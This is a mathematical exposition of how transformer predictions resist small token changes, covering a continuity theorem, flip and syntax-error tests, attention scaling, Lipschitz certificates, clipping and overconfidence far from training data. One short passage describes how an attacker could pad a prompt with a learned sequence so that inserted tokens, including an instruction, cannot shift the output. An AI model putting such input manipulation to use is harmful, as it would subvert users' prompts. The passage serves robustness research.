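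Altering a small share of the text can therefore badly disturb its beginning. Suppose the first 10 tokens of a 1,000-token text are altered. The tenth token then attends only to altered tokens. The altered share falls to half for the twentieth token, 5% for the two-hundredth and 1% for the last. The errors in the early tokens then carry over into the next layer. If both layers simply average, altering the first 1% of a long text can change the last token's average in the first layer by 1% of the largest possible change, and in the second layer by about 5.6%.

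Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proved that this growth stays under control. Let T(α) be the model's probabilities for the next token after a text α, and let d be relative Hamming distance. Then

For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 that works for texts of every length. If two texts α and β have the same length and the same last token, and d(α, β) ≤ δ, then T(α) and T(β) differ by at most ε in every coordinate.

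Here δ is chosen before n, so the same fraction of altered tokens works at every length. If δ could depend on n, the statement would be trivially true, because δ = 1/(2n) is less than one token's share of the text and so permits no changes.

The theorem requires the token embeddings and the positional encodings, which represent each token's position, to stay in a compact set. The functions inside each layer must be continuous, and the attention weights must be positive. Softmax attention with the common sinusoidal or rotary encodings meets these conditions. The last token must also stay the same, because its vector has a direct path to the output. A model could base its prediction on that token alone, so replacing it could change the prediction completely.

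### From layer to layer

The proof follows two sequences of vectors through the model. They are globally similar to within δ if they are at most δ apart at all but a share δ of the positions. For example, two sequences of 1,000 vectors are globally similar to within 0.02 if 980 pairs are at most 0.02 apart, however far apart the other 20 are. The proof has four steps:

1. At the start, the embeddings of α and β agree wherever the tokens agree. The two sequences are therefore globally similar to within δ, and their last vectors are equal.
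2. On a compact set, the unnormalized attention weights have a smallest value c > 0 and a largest value C. The dissimilar positions together receive at most a share δC/c of the last token's attention. With c = 1, C = 10 and δ = 0.001, that is 1%. At all other positions, the vectors have barely moved, so by the Heine–Cantor theorem their weights and values have barely changed. The last token's output is therefore almost the same for both texts.
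3. The same reasoning applies to an earlier token j if we treat the first j tokens as the whole text. It fails near the beginning, so the proof gives up on the first ε/2 of the text. After that point, the dissimilar share of what any token sees is at most 2δ/ε. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the proof gives up on the first 5%, and the share afterwards is at most 0.2%. The outputs are then globally similar to within ε, provided δ is small enough.
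4. Each output is a continuous function of an input vector and a weighted average, both from a compact set. The outputs therefore lie in another compact set, which does not depend on n, and steps 2 and 3 apply to the next layer.

The proof applies the Heine–Cantor theorem only to functions of two or three vectors, whose dimension is the same for every text, so the set of all texts does not have to be compact.

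### Tests on language models

Pasten and colleagues gave models a string of 190 zeros and had them predict the next symbol. They then flipped randomly chosen zeros to ones, leaving the last symbol alone, and counted how many of 100 such strings changed the prediction. One flip never changed any model's prediction, and nine flips changed predictions for only two models.

Flips had the most effect near the end and almost none near the beginning. Early tokens are still the hard case in the proof because of the effect they could have in the worst case.

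This test is weak evidence of a defect, because even a good model should predict another zero after 189 zeros and a stray 1.

In the second test, the correct answer does change. The researchers wrote 100 Python functions in two versions, one correct and one with a syntax error, and asked the models whether the code would compile. The two versions differed in a single token, such as "for" in place of "=". Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer in 21% of the pairs and Phi-4 in none. Larger Gemma 3 models changed theirs more often than smaller ones. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini did much better but still failed in at least 20% of cases.

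The theorem may not explain these failures. A model that cannot recognize syntax errors also gives both versions the same answer, however short the code is. On functions of fewer than 100 tokens, models trained to follow instructions failed in more than 15% of cases, and models without that training failed in more than 80%.

The third test used periodic strings, which repeat a block of zeros followed by a single 1. The models saw up to ten repetitions of the pattern and had to continue it for 505 steps without an error. Llama-2-7B succeeded up to a critical period and failed beyond it, though seeing more repetitions raised this limit. With ten repetitions, most other models were nearly perfect for periods up to about 10 and failed at some longer period. Two small Gemma models were exceptions. When Llama-2-7B failed, it typically wrote another zero instead of the 1.

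These tests cover models from GPT-2 to o4-mini, so the failure rates are out of date. The theorem also applies to newer models if they meet its conditions.

### How large is the permitted share?

The theorem gives no value for δ, and the proof leads to tiny ones. If attention scores lie between −10 and 10, the ratio C/c is e²⁰, or about 485 million. To keep the altered tokens' share of attention below 1%, δ must be below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. A text would need about 50 billion tokens for such a δ to allow one token to be replaced.

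Further layers make the share even smaller. Even if step 2 passed on disturbances without magnifying them, step 3 would need an input tolerance of ε²/2 for an output tolerance of ε. For a tolerance of 0.1 after two layers, the tolerance would have to be 0.005 after the first layer and 0.0000125 before it. The proof uses loose estimates, so the true δ may be much larger, but finding a better value would take a different calculation.

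Tests can give upper limits for δ. If altering one token in a text of n tokens changes a probability by more than ε, δ for that ε must be below 1/n. The Python functions in the main test had more than 100 tokens, so each clear change in Llama's answer implies that its δ is below 1%. A model that can reliably find one decisive word in a document of 100,000 tokens must have a δ below 0.00001.

Real models also have a maximum text length N. Any δ below 1/N is then trivially valid, because two different texts cannot be that close. The theorem is useful in practice only if δ is at least 1/N, and the proof does not establish this for any trained model. The insensitivity in the tests is much greater than the proof guarantees, and may come largely from training.

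For the same reason, the theorem does not provide a usable certificate. Unlike a Levenshtein certificate, it also covers only replacements.

### The price of ignoring small changes

Ignoring a small share of altered tokens is useful if they are typing errors, but harmful if one of them decides the answer. Suppose two contracts of 100,000 tokens differ only in the word "not", which changes the correct answer, and δ for ε = 0.1 is at least 0.00001. Each answer's probability then differs by at most 0.1 between the two contracts. If the model answers correctly for one contract, with a probability more than 0.2 above that of any other answer, it must give the same answer for the other contract, where that answer is wrong.

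The same limit applies to copying a random string. Suppose two strings differ only in their fiftieth token, and a model has already copied the first 49. The two prompts are almost identical and end in the same token, but the correct next tokens differ. If the strings are long enough, the model cannot be confident and correct in both cases.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, trained language models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to a length that depended on the model, then fell abruptly. This fits the theorem, but the models had also never been trained on longer strings. Meyer and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the limited precision of computer arithmetic. If a model cannot distinguish inputs that are close enough in Wasserstein distance,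 it can produce only finitely many different outputs, however long the prompt. It then cannot generate most long strings, so it cannot copy them. The assumption already includes a kind of insensitivity at every length, and Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that it is not trivial.

Pasten and colleagues derive a more general limit for infinite sequences. A model eventually learns a sequence if, from some point on, it always predicts the next token correctly with at least some fixed lead. They prove in their isolation theorem that if a model eventually learns a sequence α, there is a distance δ such that every sequence it eventually learns within δ of α differs from α in only finitely many places.

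If δ is small enough, the model's predictions for α and β are nearly equal on long, similar beginnings. At a place where the last tokens agree but the next ones differ, the model confidently predicts α's next token in both cases, so it is wrong about β. This error recurs because the sequences differ infinitely often.

The simplest example is the sequence of zeros. The table compares it with sequences that have a 1 at certain positions and zeros elsewhere:

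| Positions of the 1s | Distance from all zeros, first 1,000 symbols | First 1,000,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of 2 | 1.0% | 0.002% |
| Squares | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Primes | 16.8% | 7.8% |

All three distances tend to zero, so the distance between any two of the sequences also tends to zero. A compact model can eventually learn at most one of the four.

Periodic sequences are even simpler, but no compact model can learn them all. The sequence that repeats k − 1 zeros followed by a 1 is at distance 1/k from the all-zeros sequence. If a model has learned the all-zeros sequence and its δ there is 0.01, it cannot learn this pattern for any k of 100 or more. For any finite collection of periodic sequences, some model can learn them all. The alternative, which the "doubts" in the paper's title refer to, is to predict correctly with a lead that shrinks to zero, as Chiang and Cholak's parity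 model does.

An attacker could exploit the same insensitivity. If a prompt starts with a long enough stretch of a sequence the model has learned, a small share of other tokens added after it cannot change the prediction, as long as the final token is fixed. For δ = 0.01, 99,000 learned tokens could prevent almost 1,000 others, including an instruction, from changing the prediction.

### Sharper attention and unbounded positions

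The theorem does not apply to a model that breaks one of its conditions, for example by multiplying attention scores by log n. Suppose the first token has a score of 1 and the other n − 1 tokens have a score of 0. Without scaling, the first token's weight is e/(e + n − 1), which is only 0.27% at n = 1,000. With scaling, its weight is n/(2n − 1), which is above one half at every length.

Chiang and Cholak tested this on a task where the answer depends only on the first bit. Ordinary transformers trained on strings of up to 300 bits made errors on strings of 1,000, and those trained on 10 bits did little better than guessing. With scaling, all the transformers reached perfect accuracy. In English–Vietnamese translation, scaling raised the BLEU quality score from 11.4 to 12.4 when the model trained on short sentences and translated long ones. Scaling made no significant difference when the training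 and test lengths matched.

Pasten and colleagues also found that scaled attention made language models markedly more sensitive to flips in the string of zeros. However, the uniform bound no longer holds, because when a single token can keep half of the attention at every length, two texts at distance 1/n can produce very different outputs.

Qwen models multiply attention scores by log n, where n is the number of tokens, and the context-extension method YaRN multiplies them by (log n)², according to *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The paper analyzes a case in which each token has a score of 1 with itself and ρ with every other token, and all scores are multiplied by γ log n. As n grows, attention becomes almost uniform if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), while each token attends only to itself if γ is above that threshold. For ρ = 0.5, the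 threshold is 2. The right scaling also depends on how the tokens are arranged. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) finds that for random tokens in d dimensions, the critical factor grows like n^(2/(d − 1)), because longer texts contain more tokens that closely match any given query.

Unbounded positional encodings can also keep a single token's influence from shrinking as the text grows. Suppose a token's attention score falls by 1 for each step back. In a long text with otherwise equal scores, the last token then gives 63% of its attention to itself and 23% to the token before it, regardless of length, so replacing that neighbour can still have a large effect. Pasten and colleagues also point to a transformer by Kozachinskiy and Steifer that uses unbounded positions to compute parity.

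### Normalization without its small constant

Without its small constant ε, LayerNorm scales even a very small vector up to a fixed size. Chiang and Cholak used this to turn the shrinking scores of their parity model into scores of constant size, so they could make the model as confident as they wanted at every length.

This breaks the theorem's continuity condition, but practical software always uses a positive ε. With the common value ε = 0.00001, normalizing the parity score at the end raises it from 0.00015 to about 0.05 at n = 100, but only to about 0.0005 at n = 1,000, and the margin still tends to zero as n grows.

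A suitable network may also be almost impossible to train. Chiang and Cholak tried many settings without getting a transformer to learn parity. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this with average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function, this is the average number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For n-bit inputs, it is n for parity, about √n for a majority vote, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit. They prove that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to n, tiny random changes to its weights substantially change its predictions on long inputs. Training would therefore have to find an extremely small region of weights and stay within it.

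This measure predicts learning better than Hahn's bound. Under that bound, a function is difficult if changing a single bit can change its output, which is true of both parity and the function that returns the first bit. In practice, transformers learn the first-bit function easily and parity hardly at all.

### Reasoning that grows with the input

The theorem still applies if a model writes a fixed number of intermediate steps before it answers, because extra layers could do the same work. The proof no longer works if the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

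For parity, the model could write down the running result after each bit. Each new result depends on the previous one, which can be the last token and so is exempt from the bound. But the model still has to pick out the right input bit, which is difficult when attention spreads over the whole text.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with unlimited reasoning steps can perform any computation a computer can. The proof uses them to simulate counter machines, which add to and subtract from a few counters and test them for zero. However, these transformers multiply attention scores by log n and contain units that jump from 0 to 1, so they violate the conditions of the continuity theorem. The proof therefore does not settle what unlimited reasoning can do with plain softmax attention and compact positions. The method can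 also be very slow, because counter machines can need exponentially more steps than the Turing machines they simulate (*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, 2026).

### Longer inputs that are finer samples

For some inputs, all lengths do fit into one compact family. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026), in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, consider sequences that sample a curve over a fixed period, such as an hour of measurements recorded at 60 or 3,600 points. They require the bounded vectors z₁, …, zₙ to satisfy

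‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ ≤ ω(|i − j|/n)

for a single modulus of continuity ω that is the same for every n. Neighbouring vectors then draw together as sampling becomes finer. The sequences, together with the curves they approach, form a compact family.

Furuya and colleagues prove that one transformer with fixed weights can approximate a left-to-right rule to any chosen accuracy at all sampling rates if and only if the rule approaches a continuous rule on curves. One attention layer followed by a small ReLU network is enough, but its width may depend on the accuracy.

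Text does not satisfy their condition. If a text alternates between two words, the distance between neighbouring embeddings stays the same as the text's length n grows, while the bound on that distance, ω(1/n), shrinks to zero. In experiments, Furuya and colleagues found support for the condition in physical time series at the scales they measured, and used text embeddings as a contrasting case.

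## What is left of the guarantee when real inputs are not confined to a compact set?

Texts can be arbitrarily long, and many measurements, such as prices and the sizes of bank transfers, have no natural maximum. A camera records each pixel value between fixed limits, and a sound recording has limited volume, but engineers can sample the sound ever more finely, so the number of values in the recording has no maximum.

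| Input | Set of possible inputs | Compact? | Score functions with a uniform bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image of fixed size | the cube [0, 1]ⁿ | yes | all continuous ones |
| n prices or sensor readings | all of ℝⁿ | no, it is unbounded | only some, such as Lipschitz ones |
| Signal of limited strength at any resolution | a ball in an infinite-dimensional space | no, although it is closed and bounded | only some, such as those with one Lipschitz constant for all resolutions |

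Affine layers and ReLU units keep their Lipschitz bound on unbounded inputs, while gated blocks without normalization lose it. The limit on the size of numbers a computer can represent hardly helps, because a 32-bit floating-point number can be as large as 3.4 × 10³⁸, and up to that limit x² has a Lipschitz constant of about 7 × 10³⁸.

### Clipping extreme values

Camera pixel values are bounded because a sensor that receives too much light records pure white, however bright the scene is. Software can clip any other measurement too, replacing values below a lower limit with that limit and values above an upper limit with the upper one. The result, P(x), is the point nearest to x in the box defined by these limits.

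Clipping each coordinate of an input x to fixed limits gives a point P(x) in a compact box, and it never increases distances. If two values of a coordinate are s and t, with s less than t, the clipped values differ by the length of the part of the interval from s to t that lies within the limits, which is at most t − s. This holds for every coordinate, so ‖P(x) − P(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖. Because the box is compact, any continuous score function F has a safe distance δ there for each tolerated output change. The same δ works for F(P(x)) on all of ℝⁿ. For example, if software clips x to between −10 and 10 before squaring it, the score has Lipschitz constant 20 everywhere.

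The drawback of clipping is that the classifier can't distinguish between extreme inputs. If a medical program clips body temperatures at 45 °C, a reading of 4,500 °C from a broken thermometer becomes 45 °C and receives the same label as a dangerously ill patient. The broken reading also has a safe radius of more than 4,000 degrees, because it can change by that much without affecting the score.

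A program can instead reject values outside the box. In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) do this for tables of measurements. They count everything outside a box ten standard deviations wide along each axis as anomalous. Rejection separates 4,500 °C from 45 °C, but it adds a decision boundary at the edge of the box, where a tiny change in the input can turn an ordinary label into a rejection.

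### A compact set that holds 99.9% of the data

For any probability distribution on ℝⁿ and any share below 100%, some closed ball contains at least that share of the inputs. The ball is compact, so every continuous score function has a uniform bound on the ball. The size of the bound depends on how often the distribution produces extreme values.

The quadratic score F(x) = x² has Lipschitz constant 2B on the interval from −B to B, so changing x by less than 1/(2B) within that interval changes the score by less than 1. The table compares a standard Gaussian input with a heavy-tailed one, whose absolute value exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t ≥ 1.

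| Share of inputs between −B and B | Gaussian: B | Safe distance | Heavy-tailed: B | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.58 | 0.19 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 99.9% | 3.29 | 0.15 | 31.6 | 0.016 |
| 99.99% | 3.89 | 0.13 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 99.9999% | 4.89 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |

Raising the share from 99% to 99.9999% roughly halves the safe distance for the Gaussian input but divides it by 100 for the heavy-tailed input.

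The bound does not cover inputs outside the compact set. Suppose a sensor takes one heavy-tailed reading per second and an engineer chooses the 99.9% interval. About 86 readings a day fall outside it, and a little less than one a day exceeds 316 in absolute value. At 316, the supposedly safe change of 0.016 alters the score by 10 instead of 1. An attacker who can choose the input can supply such a reading at any time. Even for an input inside the interval, the certified radius cannot exceed the distance to the nearest endpoint.

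When each input has many measurements, a larger share of inputs falls outside the compact set. If 100 independent measurements each stay within their limits 99.9% of the time, only 90.5% of inputs have every measurement within its limits. Raising that share to 99.9% requires limits that contain 99.999% of each measurement's values. For the heavy-tailed distribution, that means B = 316.

Engineers also have to choose the limits from a sample. If 2,995 fresh, independent inputs all fall inside a set chosen beforehand, engineers can be 95% confident that the set contains at least 99.9% of the distribution. This holds only while the distribution stays the same. A rule based on standard deviations can be less reliable. If the box used by Béthune and colleagues is centred on the mean, its edges are five standard deviations away. A Gaussian value falls outside about once in 1.7 million times, but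 for an arbitrary distribution with finite variance, the guarantee is only that at most 4% of values do. The heavy-tailed distribution in the table has infinite variance, so the rule gives no fixed box, and the estimated standard deviation tends to increase without limit as the sample grows.

### Confident answers far from the data

If a network is globally Lipschitz, the guarantee does not require inputs to lie in a compact set. Brau and colleagues state in their theorem that the margin certificate is valid at every point of ℝⁿ. But far from the training data, there may be no evidence that a stable label is correct.

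Suppose a classifier with a one-dimensional input x gives its two classes the scores x/2 and −x/2, and all its training data lie between −3 and 3. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 88% at x = 2 and 99.995% at x = 10. The margin is |x| and the score vector has Lipschitz constant 1/√2, so the certified radius is also |x|. An input at x = 100 therefore has a certified radius of 100, even though it is far outside the training range, while no training input has a radius above 3.

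Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this is typical of ReLU networks. Such a network is affine on each of finitely many convex regions. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The point αx moves along a straight ray, which cannot leave a convex region and later return to it. After finitely many crossings, it therefore stays in one region, where the score of class k is

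α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

for some fixed vector vₖ and number aₖ. For almost every x, one class has the largest vₖ · x, provided that no two classes share the same vector in that region. Its lead over every other class then grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability tends to 1. With ten classes, a lead of 10 over each of the others already gives 99.96%.

A Lipschitz limit on a ReLU network does not prevent the problem, because the certified radius grows with the lead. The same argument covers every network that is affine on finitely many convex regions, including the 1-Lipschitz networks with sorting units that Béthune and colleagues use. Dividing all scores by a constant only delays the rise in confidence. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis, shows that averaging several networks doesn't solve the problem either. It also shows that the probabilities of ReLU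 networks become less and less sensitive to small input changes as the inputs become extreme, which is where the outputs are least justified.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because αx eventually leaves the cube. Hein and colleagues therefore also scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in some class, then clipped the pixel values back to between 0 and 1. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained by their own method, ACET, which searches near noise images for the input with the highest confidence and trains the network to be unsure about it.

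| Training images | Ordinary: median scale α | Ordinary: still over 95% confident after clipping | ACET: median scale α | ACET: still over 95% confident after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

Clipping hardly reduced the confidence of ordinary networks, so a compact domain does not by itself prevent confident predictions on meaningless inputs. ACET greatly reduced confidence on such inputs inside the cube, with almost no effect on test error. Outside the cube, the theorem still applied, and scaling an input by a large enough α always produced high confidence.

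### Making the network unsure

Radial basis function networks, an older design, do have low confidence far from the data. Each class score is a weighted sum of bumps exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²) centred on the training points xₗ. Far from all the training points, every score is close to zero, so every class gets about the same probability. Hein and colleagues calculate the distance needed for this. With ten classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ by at most 100 in total between any two classes, every probability lies between 9% and 11% once x is at least 2.64 from the nearest training point. Each bump is Lipschitz, so the network also has a global Lipschitz bound. Its margins, and therefore its certified radii, shrink to zero far from the data.

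*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) adds an extra "unfamiliar" class to ReLU networks. Its score is a weighted sum of the squares of the network's last hidden features, with positive weights. The ordinary scores grow at most linearly along a ray, so the extra class's score eventually overtakes them. The tests used random noise, either multiplied by 10,000 or shifted by 10,000 in a random direction. With thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images, ordinary networks accepted at least 99.4% of these inputs on all five image collections, while networks with the extra class accepted none.

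With PreLoad, a CIFAR-10 network wrongly accepted 6.0% of more realistic unfamiliar images, compared with 51.1% after ordinary training. A CIFAR-100 network accepted 25.9%, compared with 77.2%.

PreLoad gives up the uniform bound on the scores, because squares of growing features are not uniformly continuous on an unbounded domain. If the Lipschitz constant is known, a linear score is enough. Suppose each class score Fᵢ has Lipschitz constant at most K, and let c be a point in the middle of the data. Then Fᵢ(x) ≤ Fᵢ(c) + K‖x − c‖, so an extra class with score

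2K‖x − c‖ − b

wins as soon as K‖x − c‖ exceeds b plus the largest Fᵢ(c). With K = 1, b = 10 and a largest score of 5 at c, this happens beyond a distance of 15. All scores remain Lipschitz, with constants of at most 2K. But this extra class detects only inputs that are far from c, and misses unfamiliar inputs in gaps within the data.

Béthune and colleagues train a 1-Lipschitz network to approximate the signed distance to the edge of the region that the data occupy, which is positive inside and negative outside. An input with a score of −5 cannot reach a positive score through any change smaller than 5, even if the network has learned the distance imperfectly. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) also relies on a Lipschitz bound, in this case on the network's embedding, and uses extreme value theory to model the smallest distances between classes.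 With a chosen probability, the classifier abstains on an adversarial example unless the attacker's change was larger than a calculated minimum.

Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalization also keeps the class scores bounded, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. The upper limit may still be high, since with two classes, a score lead of 20 gives the leading class a probability of 99.9999998%.

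Distance from the data is an imperfect guide to whether a network should answer. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, tested models on a wave pattern that follows an exact rule. Given that rule, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant questions. Neural networks answered these questions wrongly with high confidence, while distance-based methods marked them as the most uncertain. A model that always abstains far from its data avoids these confident errors but also withholds answers that the data support. Rocha and colleagues also caution that the theorem by Hein and colleagues does not automatically cover smooth activations. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but the GELU network they measured diverged on both sides.

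### Why approximation theorems need a compact set

Many results about what networks can do apply only to compact sets. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) introduces universal approximation as the property that, for any continuous function, compact set and tolerance, some network approximates the function to within that tolerance on the set. The theorems about provably robust and stable networks also assume a compact set. A larger set may require a different network, and the theorems do not bound the error outside the set.

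No ReLU network can approximate x² to within a fixed error on the whole line. Suppose a function f had a network g within ε/3 of it at every input. The network is uniformly continuous, so g(x) and g(y) differ by less than ε/3 whenever x and y are close enough, and

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − g(y)| + |g(y) − f(y)| < ε.

If such a network exists for every ε, then f is uniformly continuous, which x² is not.

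However, uniform continuity of f does not ensure that a ReLU network can approximate it closely on an unbounded domain. The function sin(x) has Lipschitz constant 1, but a ReLU network with one input eventually becomes a straight line. A sloping line gets arbitrarily far from sin(x), and a horizontal one is off by at least 1 somewhere in every period. No ReLU network of any size therefore has a smaller maximum error on the whole line than the constant 0, whose maximum error is 1. If the correct label is the sign of sin(x), a finite ReLU network eventually stops switching labels and is wrong on infinitely many intervals. Between −1,000 and 1,000, the correct label switches only 637 times, and a large enough network can learn every switch.

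van Nuland (2024), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, proves which functions networks can approximate uniformly on all of ℝⁿ. For ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and most other common activations, one hidden layer is enough for any continuous function that tends to zero in all directions. For sigmoid-like activations, which have different limits on the left and right, van Nuland describes all functions that networks can approximate. With one input, they are exactly the continuous functions that have a finite limit at each end.

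With two unbounded inputs, networks with two hidden layers can approximate some continuous functions that networks with one cannot, a difference that does not exist on a compact set. Let h(x) rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stay constant elsewhere. The product h(x)h(y) is a smoothed version of "x and y are both positive". Two layers of sigmoid units can approximate it as closely as desired, but a single layer always has an error of at least 1/4 somewhere.

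This follows from adding a function's limits at the two ends of a straight line through the origin. For a sigmoid unit, the sum is the same for almost every line, because one end approaches the unit's left limit and the other its right limit. The sum for a one-layer network is therefore also the same for almost every line. For h(x)h(y), the sum is 1 on lines where x and y have the same sign and 0 on lines where they have opposite signs. Any constant differs from one of these sums by at least 1/2, so the network's error is at least 1/4 at one end of some line.

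Other theorems cover unbounded domains by allowing larger errors for larger inputs. Neufeld and Schmocker (2024), in *Universal approximation results for neural networks with non-polynomial activation function*, divide the error at x by (1 + ‖x‖)^γ for a chosen power γ. With γ = 3, a ReLU network can approximate x² to any tolerance in this weighted sense. But a weighted error of 0.001 permits an actual error of 1 at x = 9, 1,000 at x = 99, and one million at x = 999, which is slightly more than x² itself. Such a network may mislabel large inputs unless the margin grows at least as fast as the permitted error.

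### Signals at ever finer resolution

A recording with n samples is a point in ℝⁿ, and limiting its strength confines it to a compact ball. As n grows, recordings approach signals f(t) defined at every time t from 0 to 1. Their distance is the root mean square difference,

‖f − g‖ = √(∫ (f(t) − g(t))² dt).

The closed unit ball contains all signals of strength at most 1. It is closed and bounded but not compact, because the Heine–Borel theorem requires a finite number of dimensions. To see this, consider the pure tones eₖ(t) = √2 · sin(πkt) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each has strength 1, and the integral of the product of any two different tones is zero. Therefore

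‖eⱼ − eₖ‖² = ‖eⱼ‖² + ‖eₖ‖² = 2,

and any two tones are √2 apart. Now cover the unit ball with open balls of radius √2/2. Two points in the same open ball are less than √2 apart, so each ball contains at most one tone. Finitely many balls cannot contain infinitely many tones, so this cover has no finite subcover.

Continuity on the unit ball therefore does not imply uniform continuity. For each k ≥ 2, let the score be 1 at tone eₖ, fall linearly to 0 at distance 1/k, and be 0 elsewhere. The regions where the score is nonzero are more than 0.5 apart, so the score is continuous. But lowering the volume of the thousandth tone by 0.1% changes the score from 1 to 0, and lowering the millionth by only 0.0001% does the same.

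A recording with n samples can distinguish only about n of these tones, so at any fixed resolution the score has a positive safe distance. This distance is roughly proportional to 1/n, so no single value works at every resolution. A certificate for recordings with 8,000 samples may fail for the same sounds recorded with 48,000.

Ordinary measurements can have this problem too. Suppose a score is the average steepness of a one-second recording, calculated as the average size of the difference between neighbouring samples, multiplied by the number of samples n. Adding ε and −ε to alternate samples, a disturbance of strength ε, can change the score by about 2nε. At 44,100 samples per second, a disturbance of 0.00001 can change the average steepness by 0.88. But the average volume changes by at most the strength of the disturbance at every resolution.

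A filter that keeps only the first K tones solves the problem the same way clipping does. It never increases distances, and it maps the unit ball to a compact set of dimension K, so a continuous score calculated from the filtered signal has one safe distance for all resolutions. However, the score ignores the finer detail that the filter removes.

Another way to restore compactness is to consider only bounded signals whose slope never exceeds some number M. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, these signals form a compact set if the distance between two signals is their largest difference at any time. The guarantee then applies only if the disturbed signal also belongs to this set. At n samples per unit time, alternating noise of size ε has a slope of about 2εn, which exceeds M when n is large enough, however faint the noise is.

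Lipschitz networks need neither restriction, but their constant must be stated for the right distance. The Euclidean distance between two recordings of n samples is √n times their root mean square difference. At 44,100 samples, a network with a Euclidean constant of 1 can have a constant of 210 for root mean square distance. A certified Euclidean radius of 0.64 at this length, whether from a Lipschitz network or from randomized smoothing, covers only faint noise, with a root mean square of at most about 0.003. The radius would have to double to cover the same noise at four times the resolution.
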